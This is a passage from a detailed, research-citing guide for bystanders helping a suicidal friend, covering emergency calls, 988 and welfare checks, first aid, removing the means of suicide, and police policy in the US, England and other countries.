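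Until the crew arrives, he should stay with her and move any remaining medicines out of her reach. She should not eat or drink anything unless the call taker or the poison centre advises it. He should not make her vomit or give her salt water, milk or charcoal as a home remedy. Vomiting can bring a harmful substance back through the throat, or into the lungs if she becomes drowsy, and it doesn't reliably empty the stomach. She still needs to go to hospital even if she has already vomited. He should tell the call taker at once if she becomes sleepy or confused or has a seizure, and start CPR if she becomes unresponsive and stops breathing normally.

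### An attempt under way

A suicide attempt is under way when the person has begun to harm herself and the danger has not passed. The bystander should call 911 immediately, even if she has no serious injury yet, without first calling a crisis line or another relative for a second opinion.

The caller should tell the call taker that a suicide attempt is happening now, whether the person is awake and breathing, whether there is heavy bleeding, and what danger remains. If the person is behind a locked door, the caller should mention it so the call taker can send a crew able to force it. The caller should also report anything that makes the place unsafe to enter, because a rescuer overcome by the same danger can't help and becomes a second patient.

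If the bystander can end the danger to the other person without putting himself at risk, he should do that first and then give first aid. If she is bleeding heavily, he should press hard on the wound with a cloth until the emergency crew takes over. If she is unresponsive and not breathing normally, he should start CPR. If she may have injured her neck or back, he should avoid moving her unless she is still in danger where she is or he needs to turn her to give CPR.

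A bystander should not decide that it is too late to help. The American Heart Association's 2025 summary describes early, high-quality CPR and prompt defibrillation as the most important interventions associated with better outcomes when an adult's heart stops. Around 10% of people whom ambulance crews treat for cardiac arrest outside hospital survive to be discharged. About 85% of survivors, including those whose hearts stopped in hospital, have a good neurological outcome. CPR is therefore worth starting even when the person looks dead, although these figures cover every cause of cardiac arrest, most of them unrelated to suicide.

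An attempt may also stop before the crew arrives, because the person changes her mind or somebody interrupts her. The bystander should still call, or stay on the line if he has already called. Shock and adrenaline can hide pain, and some injuries look minor at first. Even if she is unhurt, she had the means and the intention to act a few minutes ago, and she could try again as soon as he leaves the room.

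If she is awake, he can talk to her while they wait. Healthwise suggests speaking openly, telling the person you don't want them to die, and not arguing or denying their feelings, because an argument can make them feel even less in control. SAMHSA gives health workers similar scripts, with short sentences that offer to take things one step at a time, and a friend can say much the same in his own words. He should tell her that help is on its way and not demand an explanation, which she may be unable to give and he doesn't need yet.

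If someone else can meet the ambulance, he should stay with her. He should not agree to keep the attempt secret or to cancel the ambulance just because she has calmed down. If she refuses to go with the crew, they will have to decide what they can lawfully do, and he should tell them exactly what he saw and heard.

### A weapon in hand

If the friend is holding a gun, the bystander should call 911 even if she says she won't use it, because she could change her mind and act before he could respond. If the gun is stored at home and she doesn't intend to use it tonight, he should call 988 rather than 911, and then put the gun out of her reach.

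A weapon on the table beside her is as dangerous as one in her hand, since she can pick it up in a second. The danger is the same if she has just gone to fetch it. If the weapon is locked away but she says she will use it tonight, he should call 911 before she can get it.

The bystander's own safety comes before staying with her. SAMHSA tells health workers to stay with a patient at imminent risk until responders arrive. Healthwise advises staying only if you feel safe, which is much better advice when there is a weapon. Someone who intends to kill only herself can still injure another person by accident, in a struggle or because she panics. If he can leave, he should get out of her sight, take children and anyone else with him, and call from behind a solid wall or from another building. He can keep talking to her by phone if the call taker agrees.

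If he can't leave safely, he should keep his distance and his hands visible, speak quietly and avoid sudden movements. He can ask her to put the weapon down and walk away from it. He should not ask her to hand it to him, because that brings them both close to it at the most dangerous moment, and he should never try to grab it. Threatening her or daring her to go through with it is dangerous even when he is almost sure she doesn't mean it.

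SAMHSA notes that police typically attend crises with potential violence, so officers will probably arrive first. Ambulance crews and mobile crisis teams often wait nearby until the police say that it is safe to enter. A frightened officer with little information is a danger to the person in crisis, and a later section covers how often police visits end badly. The caller can lower that risk by giving precise answers to these questions:

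- What is the weapon, and is it in her hand, beside her or in another room?
- Has she used it, or threatened anyone other than herself?
- Is it loaded, if he knows?
- Who else is in the building, and where is he?
- What does she look like, and what is she wearing?
- Does she have a mental illness, a hearing problem or anything else that could stop her from following shouted orders?

If it is true, the caller should say clearly that the person is suicidal and that this is not a burglary or an assault. The caller should never leave out the weapon in the hope of a gentler response, because officers are more likely to react badly if they discover it at the door than if they expected it.

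He should also ask for officers with mental health crisis training. Many American police forces have a Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) programme, which, according to SAMHSA, trains officers to de-escalate these situations and connect people with care. He can ask, "Is there a CIT officer available?" The request may not change who comes, since there may be no CIT officer on duty, but it takes only a few seconds and the dispatcher may learn something useful about the call from it. If no CIT officer is available, he should not hang up or wait for a better-trained officer.

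If the situation changes before the police arrive, the bystander should tell the call taker immediately. Officers will approach the house differently if she has put the weapon down and moved to another room. When they arrive, the bystander should keep his hands empty, follow their instructions and avoid getting between them and her.

### Do Good Samaritan laws protect the caller?

A bystander who has used drugs with the person, or has some at home, may hesitate to call for fear of arrest. Overdose Good Samaritan laws are meant to deal with this fear. GAO counted 47 American states, plus the District of Columbia, with such a law in 2021, and Texas and Kansas have passed laws since. These laws typically protect someone who seeks help in good faith for an overdose from arrest, charge or prosecution for possessing a small amount of drugs, and they usually protect the person who overdosed as well.

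These laws vary by state, and a caller can't safely assume immunity for everything the police might find. Some states prevent the arrest itself, while others only let the caller raise the law as a defence in court. Many require the caller to stay at the scene, give a name and cooperate with responders. The laws generally don't cover selling drugs, outstanding warrants or unrelated crimes, and some exclude breaches of probation or parole. Texas also restricts protection for people with certain criminal records or earlier overdose calls.

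Many suicide attempts fall outside these laws because they involve no illegal drug. A friend who reports that someone has taken her own prescribed medicine has usually committed no drug offence, so he needs no immunity. Other laws in most states protect members of the public from civil liability when they give naloxone in good faith. Older Good Samaritan laws generally protect volunteers who make an honest mistake in first aid, but not those who act recklessly.

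The evidence that overdose laws save lives is encouraging but indirect. GAO's 2021 review of 17 studies found a pattern of lower opioid death rates in states with these laws, compared with states without them or with the same states before the laws passed. States that adopted the laws often expanded access to naloxone too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Some of the studies found that people who knew about the law were more likely to call 911. Awareness varied widely among both police officers and the public, so the officer who responds may not know what protection the caller has.

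## What helps when the person has suicidal thoughts but has not acted?

A bystander whose friend has suicidal thoughts but has not acted on them can provide most of the useful help himself, with support from a crisis line. *How and Why the 5 Steps Can Help*, from the 988 Lifeline's #BeThe1To campaign, teaches five steps: ask, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. The federal National Institute of Mental Health repeats them in *5 action steps for helping someone in emotional pain* (2024). Researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

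### Where the more detailed advice comes from

Mental Health First Aid is a training programme for the public that began in Australia. Its guidelines, Mental Health First Aid International's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021), are based on a Delphi study, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds, seeing earlier results before each new vote. Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014), in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, gathered advice from 66 websites, six training courses, five books and four journal articles. They put 436 statements to 41 professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal. The guidelines include the 164 statements that at least 80% of each panel rated important or essential. For the first version, Kelly, Jorm and colleagues (2008) had accepted 30 of 114 statements, as reported in *Development of mental health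 first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*.

Jorm, Ross and Colucci (2018) point out in *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* that a trial randomly assigning friends and relatives to different ways of helping is not feasible, so the programme relies on votes. They compared eight panels from six studies that used such votes, covering the English-speaking countries, four Asian countries, and refugees and immigrants. All eight panels endorsed 18 statements, including that the helper should ask about a plan and that the lack of a plan does not make the person safe.

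Experts can agree and still be wrong, and the result depends on who votes. *Co-developing suicide prevention guidelines for Pakistan* (Kiran, Colucci and colleagues, 2025) began with 564 statements and accepted 478 (85%), using a slightly looser threshold than the English-speaking panels, which had accepted 38%. The guidelines are a good record of what experienced people recommend, but they can't show that any single action prevents suicide.

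### Asking about suicide

The bystander should ask the person directly, for example, "Are you thinking about suicide?" Asking directly shows the person that they can talk about it, and otherwise the bystander has to guess from hints. Mental Health First Aid International considers being direct more important than the exact wording. It warns against questions that make it shameful to say yes, such as asking whether the person is about to do something stupid.

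People often avoid asking about suicide because they fear the question will put the idea in the person's head. Gould and colleagues tested this in a 2005 trial with 2,342 students at high schools in New York State. Half of the students, assigned at random, answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half answered one without them. The students who were asked about suicide were no more distressed afterwards, or two days later, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who were asked seemed slightly less distressed than those who were not. A written survey is different from a friend's question, and the trial followed students for only two days. But it is good evidence against the fear, and NIMH drew the same conclusion in 2019 from studies of people at risk.

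If she says yes, he should ask whether she has a plan, whether she has the means to carry it out, and when she intends to act, since her answers decide whom he calls. He should also ask whether she has attempted suicide before and whether she has been drinking or taking drugs, which can make a person more likely to act on suicidal thoughts.

The two panels in the 2014 study differed on how much helpers should question a suicidal person. In the first round, 95% of the professionals wanted helpers to ask how, when and where the person intended to kill themselves, compared with 76% of those who had been suicidal. More of those who had been suicidal wanted to warn helpers that too many questions can make the person anxious (85% against 69%). A bystander can respect both views by asking the few questions that decide how urgent the case is, explaining why the answers are needed, and then letting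 the person talk.

### Listening

Listening gives the person some relief and the bystander better information. Bystanders can ask open questions, repeat back what they have understood, and listen to the person's reasons for wanting to die without agreeing or disagreeing. NIMH reports findings that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but these concern conversation in general and offer little guidance on which replies help most.

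The guidelines are more specific about what he should avoid: debating whether suicide is wrong, making her problems sound small, offering cheerful reassurance, or interrupting with his own stories. He should also avoid making her feel guilty. The guidelines leave out telling her that everyone loves her and would miss her, because only 33% of the professionals endorsed it, against 76% of the people who had been suicidal. He can safely tell her that he cares and wants to help, which all eight panels in the international comparison endorsed. Describing how much her death would hurt other people is riskier, because she may already think of herself as a burden.

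A person with suicidal thoughts may ask a bystander to promise not to tell anyone. The bystander should refuse and give the reason, for instance "I care about you too much to keep this secret." The bystander should also let the person help decide whom to tell, and if someone has to be told against the person's wishes, say who it will be.

### Staying, or finding someone who can

Mental Health First Aid International advises against leaving a suicidal person alone. A companion can notice changes in the person's mood or plans, and makes it harder for them to act on an impulse. Ross and colleagues also cite research in which social isolation was one of the most reliable predictors of suicide. That research doesn't show that an evening of company prevents a death, and no trial has tested whether it does.

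Nobody can stay with someone all the time for months, and some people have suicidal thoughts for that long. The panel from the Philippines was more willing than several others to let the helper check on the person regularly instead. On the first night it is better to stay, especially if the person has a plan, has been drinking or gives vague answers. After that, the person and their friends can agree on regular visits and calls.

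If he can't stay, he should ask her who else could come, then wait until that person arrives. The State of Maine's *Mental Health Awareness* (2023) advises helpers to promise only what they are willing and able to do. If a friend promises to stay up all night but falls asleep at two, she is left alone and neither of them has planned for it.

They can also write a safety plan together, which in these guidelines is an agreement about what each of them will do to keep her safe. It should cover a period she finds manageable, perhaps only until the morning. It should say what she will do rather than what she mustn't do, and include people she agrees to call at any hour. The plan is an aid to the people looking after her, and he shouldn't treat her agreement to it as a reason to leave.

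### Putting distance between her and the means

A suicidal crisis can pass, and the person is more likely to live through it if they can't quickly reach what their plan requires. Some people will find another method, but many won't look for one during the hours or days when the danger is greatest.

In 2006, for example, the Israeli army stopped letting most soldiers take their weapons home at weekends. Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate among soldiers then fell by about 40%, mainly because there were fewer deaths at weekends. Weekday suicides did not change significantly, so the soldiers did not just act on another day. The study compared the years before and after the change without a control group, and the army was also taking other steps to prevent suicide. The timing of the fall still makes reduced access to weapons the most likely explanation.

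Experts agree less about what a friend should do. The English-speaking panels rejected every statement about removing the means of suicide, in 2008 and again in 2014, because they could not agree on when and how an untrained person should do it. The panels from India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka all endorsed removing dangerous items, and the American campaigns teach it too. The disagreement is a good reason for a friend to be careful about how he removes these items, but a weak reason to leave them all in place.

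He should move these things while she is calm, and with her consent if he can. He could offer to look after them until she feels better, then use what she has told him about her plan to decide what to move first.

- **Guns.** It is best to store a gun outside the home. Some American gun shops, shooting ranges and police stations will hold one temporarily. State laws on handing a gun to a friend differ, so he should check before he takes it himself. If it has to stay, someone else should lock it up unloaded, lock the ammunition in another place and keep the keys or codes.
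- **Medicines.** Someone else can keep the medicines she needs and give her a small supply at a time, after checking with her pharmacist or doctor. She should not stop taking them. A pharmacy can often take back the ones she no longer needs.
- **Anything else in her plan.** He can take it with him when he leaves, or give it to a neighbour or relative who knows why.

A lock does little good if she knows the code. She may agree to hand something over only if she can have it back whenever she asks. The panels from India and the Philippines were more inclined than others to accept that condition. It gets the item away from her, but it also lets her take it back when she is most at risk. He could instead offer to return it on a later date that they choose with her doctor or counsellor.

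He should not search her home by force or struggle with her over an object. If she reaches for a weapon, he should get to safety and call 911.

### Calling a crisis line together

The person may find it easier to contact 988 if a helper dials, puts the phone on speaker and explains why they are calling. The person can listen at first and join in when ready. The counsellor can also help them with a safety plan. Mental Health First Aid International directs helpers to a crisis line or mental health centre when the person has a specific suicide plan or the means to carry it out. This is closer to SAMHSA's advice than to the Healthwise rule of calling 911 for any plan.

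Crisis lines probably help, though nobody has measured their effect on deaths well. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a research review, finds "some evidence" that crisis lines prevent suicide. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), earlier studies found that callers often have fewer suicidal thoughts right after the conversation. But many people call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better later even without calling.

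The most prominent recent evidence is a research letter that Patel, Liu and Jena published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. They used national death records from January 1999 to the launch of the 988 crisis line in July 2022 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide if earlier trends and seasonal patterns continued. The model projected 39,901 deaths from the launch to December 2024 (95% interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 or 11% fewer. The rate also fell, from nearly 18 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 15 since then, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026).

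The researchers also compared the states where answered calls rose most with those where they rose least.

| | Ten states with the largest rise | Ten states with the smallest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Answered calls a month, before and after | 32,635 to 80,338 | 39,835 to 49,226 |
| Increase in calls | 146.2% | 23.6% |
| Suicide deaths at ages 15 to 34, compared with projection | 18.2% lower | 10.6% lower |

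One would expect this pattern if 988 saved lives, and several other checks are consistent with that explanation. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, which makes a general fault in the death records or the model less likely. England, which had no similar change to its crisis lines, saw no comparable fall in suicides among young people. The result remained when the pandemic years were left out of the projection.

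None of this proves that 988 caused the fall. The 4,372 deaths are the difference between actual deaths and a projection of what would have happened without 988, which nobody can observe. The study also does not show whether the people who survived had contacted 988. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, notes in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with more 988 use may also have invested more in other suicide prevention.

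Additional calls probably don't explain the whole decline. In states where calls rose by less than a quarter, deaths still fell 10.6% below projection, almost the same as the national fall of 11%. If additional calls were the only cause, those states should have seen a much smaller fall. Better-funded centres might help more people per call, but something unrelated to 988 could also have reduced deaths across the country.

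The choice of age group is a weaker concern. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight across all ages, and that the large fall appeared when his team examined ages 15 to 34 separately. Researchers who look at several groups are more likely to find a large change in one by chance. But younger people use 988 more, so a larger effect among them is plausible. Among people 65 and over, fewer of whom use the line, deaths were 4.5% below projection.

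Some supporters of 988 have claimed more than the evidence shows. *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), a blog post from PolicyLab, a children's hospital research centre, acknowledges that the data do not show causality but then declares that whether 988 works is no longer the question. That question is still open, particularly for bystanders, because the study did not separate calls about a friend from calls by suicidal people themselves. A bystander still has good reason to call, because it takes little effort and gives him a trained person to talk to.

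Many people in crisis will not call unless someone suggests it. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five use 988. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more named generative AI than the Lifeline as a possible source of support.

### Following up

He should contact her the next day, and again over the following weeks, without waiting for her to ask. He can find out whether she reached a doctor or counsellor, offer to go with her, and ask again about suicidal thoughts. Messaging her without asking for anything also helps, because it shows that he still cares now that the crisis has passed.

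Motto and Bostrom (2001) tested this kind of contact in a trial of 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal crisis and had not continued with treatment. Half received short letters from hospital staff at least four times a year for five years, and the rest received none. Fewer of those who received letters died by suicide, and the difference was clearest in the first two years. Later trials of letters, postcards and phone calls have had mixed results. Because the letters came from professionals, the trial is only indirect evidence for messages from a friend, but such messages take little effort to send.

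### Does training help?

Gatekeeper training prepares relatives, teachers, sports coaches and others who are in contact with someone at risk. In the widely used Question, Persuade, Refer method, trainees learn to recognise warning signs and ask about suicide, then encourage the person to accept help, and finally guide them to a suitable service.

von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026), in *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, studied a free Dutch course based on this method. It takes about an hour and is for adults who may meet suicidal people aged roughly 12 to 25. Of the 9,182 participants in the study, 8,040 were professionals, students in vocational training or others who took it for their work. Only 947 were relatives or friends of a young person.

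Participants rated their own knowledge on a scale from 4 to 20. The average rose from 11.6 to 16.1 among those who came through work and from 9.9 to 15.8 among the rest. Confidence also rose. Knowledge and confidence both fell somewhat over the next three months but stayed above their starting levels.

Three months after the course, 913 people answered another survey, and 362 of them had talked with a young person about suicide. A group of 239 wrote about their experience of talking with a young person or finding help. Of these, 74% described applying the skills successfully, for example by asking directly about suicide or asking for more detail about plans. Some (13%) described difficulty applying them, especially when the young person had made an attempt or had been suicidal for a long time. About 30% had trouble arranging help, sometimes because of long waiting lists.

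The 74% figure comes from a small and probably unusual group of 239 people who had already acted and chose to write about it. They were less than 3% of the people who began the study, and 87% of them were there for work, so only about 31 were relatives, friends or people with a personal interest. People whose conversations went badly may have been less willing to reply.

Self-reports also can't show whether a trainee asked well, whether the young person felt safer or whether anyone avoided an attempt. The researchers had no information from the young people, no untrained group for comparison and no measure of how often participants had such conversations before the course. Knowledge and confidence straight after the course did not predict who would later talk to a young person. People who took further training were more likely to have that conversation, but they may already have been more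 motivated.

Similarly, earlier research shows that training reliably improves people's knowledge and confidence, but findings are mixed on whether it changes what they do or reduces suicidal behaviour. An hour's course is worthwhile preparation for a worried friend, but it isn't a reason to delay talking to the person tonight.

### When staying with her is not enough

A bystander's company is not enough if the bystander can't stay awake, or if the person is too drunk to follow a safety plan or refuses to give up what they would use to kill themselves. The bystander should then call 988, ask about a mobile crisis team and find a second person to help. If the person agrees, the bystander can also take them to a hospital emergency department, with someone else in the car to sit beside them.

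A bystander should call 911 if he learns that his friend has hurt herself, taken something or started an attempt, even if it happened before he arrived. Otherwise, he should usually listen for a new intention to act now, for instance if she has a plan and the means and takes back her assurance that she won't act tonight. If she had a plan but no means and then gets hold of the means, that is a reason to call 988 again at once.

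A person may show that she intends to kill herself without saying so. If she goes to get what she would use, tries to leave with it, or says that a voice is ordering her to kill herself and she can't resist, the bystander should call 911 without waiting for a clearer statement.

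## What if the person is far away, refuses help or lives in another country?

The friend who texted that she can't do this any more may live three states away. The man can ask her the same questions by phone, but he can't move anything out of her reach or let an ambulance crew in, so he has to find someone near her who can. If she tells him not to call anyone, he has to decide whether to send help against her wishes.

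### Calling 911 for someone in another city

A 911 call goes to the centre that serves the caller's own location. With few exceptions, that centre can't transfer it to another town or state, according to the National 911 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The programme tells callers to dial the ten-digit number of the police where help is needed, usually listed on that force's website.

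*Can You Call 9-1-1 For a Family Member Out of State?*, by the Texas 911 district NCT911, describes a woman in Dallas who was on the phone with her aunt in Washington State when she heard glass shatter and a man shout. Her aunt then stopped answering. A 911 call from Dallas would have reached a centre in Texas, but NCT911 explains that most police departments and sheriff's offices have a ten-digit number that still connects to the emergency system.

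The bystander can find that number by searching for "emergency communications center non-emergency number" with the name of her town, county and state. He should tell whoever answers that he is reporting an emergency in their area. If he can't find the number within a minute or so, he should call his own 911 centre, give her address first and ask the call taker to contact the centre there. Unless she has a weapon, he can then phone a neighbour or relative, who may reach her before the crew does. If she often has suicidal thoughts, he should save the number before an emergency happens.

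### Finding out where she is

She may not be at home, so he should ask early where she is, while she is still answering. If she won't say, he can check any location she shares with him through her phone, or ask her relatives, flatmates or employer. He should also give the dispatcher her mobile number. American law allows phone companies to tell the authorities where a phone is when someone may be about to die, though getting the location can take time and it may cover a wide area.

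988 routes calls by the phone's general area and doesn't receive an exact location. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, calls this georouting in *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2025). To send an ambulance, dispatchers often use geolocation, which gives a precise position such as a street address. For 988, phone companies must make the location data too coarse to identify even the nearest mast. Some organisations objected that such data are not precise enough for sending help, but the FCC gave more weight to callers' privacy. Its rule extends georouting to text messages, which the national phone companies must support by April 2027 and the others by October 2028.

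When a bystander calls, this data shows the location of his phone, not his friend's. *Will 988 call the police?* (CBS News) reports that counsellors can ask a 911 dispatcher to geolocate people who have contacted 988 themselves, in "rare situations". April Heinze of NENA told Communications Daily (2023) that responders have a problem when a 988 caller is at imminent risk and hasn't said where they are.

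911 centres can't locate every phone either. A phone without an active service plan sends no location, and the centre can't call it back. The centre can trace an internet phone only to the address its owner registered. Calls from foreign mobile phones often arrive without a precise location or a usable callback number, because the phone routes the call through its home network (Branch, 2026, *International Wireless Calls to 9-1-1*). A tourist who calls 911 for a travelling companion should therefore give the location first.

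### What happens on a welfare check?

American police forces have no single procedure for a welfare check. Usually a responder goes to the address, knocks, and tries to see and speak to the person. If she answers, the responder asks whether she is hurt and whether she is thinking of suicide, then decides whether she needs an ambulance, a crisis team or no further help. If nobody answers, officers may phone her or speak to neighbours and the building manager.

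Police can't always force their way into a home. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that they may enter without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. Whether they go in can therefore depend on what the caller reports. "She said an hour ago that she would kill herself tonight, and she has stopped answering" is much more useful than "I'm worried about her."

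State laws also let police or clinicians take a person to hospital for assessment against her will if she is a danger to herself, though the conditions vary by state. The next section covers the harm that police visits and forced treatment can do.

A short conversation at the door doesn't prove that she is safe. She may feel frightened or embarrassed and tell an officer much less than she told her friend. The bystander should keep her messages, read the most worrying ones to the dispatcher word for word, and ask for an incident number so he can call back. If the officer leaves without seeing her, he should ask the dispatcher what will happen next.

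988 centres must follow up in a similar way when they request emergency services. Their staff can stay on the line until responders arrive, check with the 911 centre or the hospital, or contact the person again. If responders didn't reach the person, staff can ask a relative to check, or ask police to keep checking until somebody knows how the person is.

### When she refuses help

If the person has suicidal thoughts but doesn't intend to act now, her refusal of help doesn't make the situation an emergency. The bystander can call 988 himself, tell her he is doing so and keep in touch with her. If she has already harmed herself or is about to act, he should call emergency services even if she objects.

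988 counsellors work under a similar rule. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires them to use the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. They may request emergency services without the person's consent only as a last resort, after trying to calm the situation and agree on something milder, or when an attempt is already in progress. In those cases they must make the request. A supervisor reviews every request afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The Lifeline scheduled its next review of the policy for May 2026.

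Vibrant Emotional Health (2022), which runs the Lifeline, defended keeping this power in its answer to a question about why the service sometimes involves police. It acknowledged the effects of forced hospital stays and the doubtful value of police in preventing suicide. Its main reason was that research indicates suicidal people are typically ambivalent about dying, so someone who refuses help may later be glad to have received it. This is a reasonable argument for acting in an emergency, but it only weakly supports overriding someone who is in no immediate danger.

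The policy also covers calls from worried friends. The centre's rules must tell counsellors to try to reach the person at risk directly. A supplemental guide, the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, allows a counsellor to judge the risk imminent from a friend's report that she wants and intends to die and is able to act on it. The guide suggests several steps short of emergency dispatch:

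- bring her into a three-way call with the friend and the counsellor
- call her therapist together, if she has one and can't or won't tell the therapist herself
- ask the friend to remove the means, stay with her until an appointment or take her to hospital
- arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team, with the friend's help
- contact her or another relative directly, if the friend can't or won't help

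The counsellor will ask the friend for his name, his contact details and how he knows her. The guide recommends letting him stay anonymous only if naming him could endanger one of them, or if his identity hardly matters, as when a stranger reports someone in clear danger. The friend may therefore be unable to send help without her learning who called.

### What happens when a friend calls 988?

About a quarter of calls to the Lifeline came from third parties, according to preliminary figures from 2011. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed study of these callers in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*. Between December 2016 and October 2018, 30 counsellors at six centres recorded 172 calls about someone they judged to be at imminent risk. Only 37% of the callers got their information by meeting the person face to face. Many of the others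 relied on texts, phone calls or social media.

The counsellors could usually find out the most urgent facts. An attempt was already under way in 18% of the calls, and in another 31% the person planned to act within a few hours. The counsellor or the caller contacted emergency services in 58.1% of the calls. They took other steps in 68.6%, most often a referral to a mobile outreach team, and took only these other steps in 41%.

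Emergency calls were more likely when information was missing. Someone contacted emergency services in 37% of cases where the counsellor could rule out an attempt in progress, 67% where nobody could say whether there was one, and 81% where an attempt was known. Emergency contact was also more common when the caller had not seen the person (68%) than when they had met face to face (44%). A bystander at a distance can therefore help a great deal by asking the person directly whether they have already done something to harm themselves.

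Counsellors contacted the person at risk in only four of the 172 calls, and callers agreed to speak with the person in 13. The current policy is newer than the study, so counsellors may now make contact more often. A bystander who thinks the person at risk would talk to a counsellor should ask for a three-way call without waiting for the counsellor to suggest it.

Gould and colleagues could not check whether the counsellors judged the risk correctly or whether the people at risk survived. When counsellors had contacted emergency services, the centres knew that responders had found the person in only 20 of 45 cases. When the caller had contacted them, the centres usually didn't know whether responders had gone.

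An older study suggests that helping relatives and friends can also help someone who won't seek help. Mishara and colleagues (2005) followed 131 people in Quebec who had called about suicidal men. The men had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts after each of the four support programmes the researchers compared, though some might have improved anyway.

### How often does 988 send emergency services?

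Crisis Now's January 2025 presentation, *A Brief Review of 988 Lifeline Imminent Risk Data Sources*, pooled six sets of reports from crisis centres. Emergency services went out after 98,191 of 5,256,133 answered calls, or 1.87%. Four of the six sets, covering about 4.2 million calls, also recorded consent. For every 10,000 of those calls, emergency services went out about 84 times with the person's agreement and 74 times without it. Another 23 times, or about one dispatch in eight, they went out but couldn't find the person.

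The Lifeline's definition of "without agreement" includes people who refuse and people who are medically unable to agree, such as someone who is unconscious.

The rates are far higher when a counsellor thinks the person is at imminent risk. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant, gives separate figures for suicidal callers and third parties. The table shows reports from 163 centres for April to September 2021.

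| Imminent-risk calls | From the person at risk | From a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 15,697 | 4,649 |
| Services sent with agreement | 26.4% | 16.0% |
| Services sent without agreement | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| Services sent, person not found | 6.1% | 3.9% |

When a friend calls, the counsellor is more likely to send help without the agreement of the person at risk than with it, probably because that person isn't on the line to agree. Drapeau writes that third-party calls had a higher proportion of dispatches overall. Among these imminent-risk calls, however, counsellors sent help for 48% of calls from third parties and 58% of calls from the people at risk. Some friends may have called 911 themselves without the centre recording it.

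All these numbers are rough. Most of the calls predate the 988 number, many centres reported voluntarily, and some submitted conflicting figures for the same month. Counsellors also recorded dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so the two categories may not match. In figures from 2007, one centre sent emergency services after 0.5% of its calls and another after 8.5%. For third-party calls, the rate ranged from zero to 20.1%. If practice still varies that much, the outcome of a friend's call may depend on which centre answers it.

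The white paper doesn't separate police from ambulances. The Crisis Now presentation does, in state figures for 2023 that also cover crisis lines other than 988. In the states that reported, police went out after an average of 2.0% of calls, ambulances after 1.5% and mobile crisis teams after 6.3%. Calling a crisis line about a friend's suicidal thoughts is therefore unlikely to lead to a police visit, but the chance is much higher if the caller reports that the friend is about to act.

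### Police attendance in England and Wales

In the United Kingdom, 999 reaches the police, ambulance and fire services. Avon and Somerset Police's *Right Care Right Person* directs people in the force's area who are worried about someone else to 999 in an emergency, and otherwise to a family doctor or NHS 111, the health service's line for urgent but less serious problems. It also lists Samaritans, a listening charity on 116 123, and Shout, a text service on 85258.

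Many police forces in England and Wales now decline some mental health calls under a policy called Right Care, Right Person. Humberside Police and the NHS created it in 2019, according to the UK government's *Agreement to support mental health care and free up police time*. The College of Policing's *Right Care Right Person* reports that before the change, Humberside officers went to an average of 1,566 incidents a month involving welfare concerns, mental health or missing people. The College of Policing (2023) published a toolkit to help other forces adopt the policy.

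According to the UK government policy paper, the police attend a mental health incident to investigate a crime or to protect people from a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. When a case falls below this threshold, local services are supposed to agree on a health-based response.

Calls from worried friends are among the most affected. Lincolnshire Adults' *The Right Care, Right Person Approach* lists ten kinds of concern where the police response may vary with the facts. They include suicidal thoughts reported by a third party, a person whose location is unknown, and someone who isn't answering the door. Suicide attempts with a confirmed injury are also listed, presumably because an ambulance crew can treat the injury and police can't. The policy still allows police to attend emergencies.

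A caller in England should therefore ask for an ambulance if the person is hurt or has taken something. A caller who wants police to check on the person should explain what makes the danger immediate, such as what the person said, when they said it and what they have with them. The police may decide not to go. In a statement in Harrogate News, police promised to tell callers when this happens and to take new information that could change the decision. The caller should then ask who will go instead, and call again if the person gets worse.

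Some health workers worry about people nobody visits. One mental health trust leader told The King's Fund that a patient might turn up in crisis six months after a missed welfare check, and nobody would know that was why. The King's Fund also found that agencies had no common understanding of risk, so a caller can't be sure that control room staff will judge the danger the same way.

### Countries with other arrangements

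In France, nurses and psychologists answer the 3114 crisis line under the supervision of a senior psychiatrist, from one or two centres in each region. They can have a rescue team sent when a caller is in immediate danger, according to *The 3114*, a journal article about the service. If someone already needs medical treatment, a bystander should still call an ambulance first, on 15 or on 112, the emergency number throughout the European Union.

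In some countries the law discourages people from asking for help. In 2023, the World Health Organization counted at least 23 countries where attempting suicide was still a crime. Pakistan abolished its penalty only recently, and families there may still hide an attempt to protect their honour. Kiran and colleagues report that the country has around 400 psychiatrists, mostly in cities, while 64% of people live in the countryside.

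The Pakistani guidelines therefore give the bystander more responsibility. They tell him to take the suicidal person to the nearest safe place, such as a hospital. If she won't hand over the means of suicide, he should first try to gain her trust, then try to take them without her knowledge. Taking them secretly could damage that trust, but the risk is easier to justify where no crisis team will come.

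Where attempting suicide is a crime, a friend who has made an attempt may fear that a hospital will report her to the police. It might, but untreated poisoning or injury can kill her, so she should still go. A local suicide prevention group or lawyer may be able to advise her about the police later.

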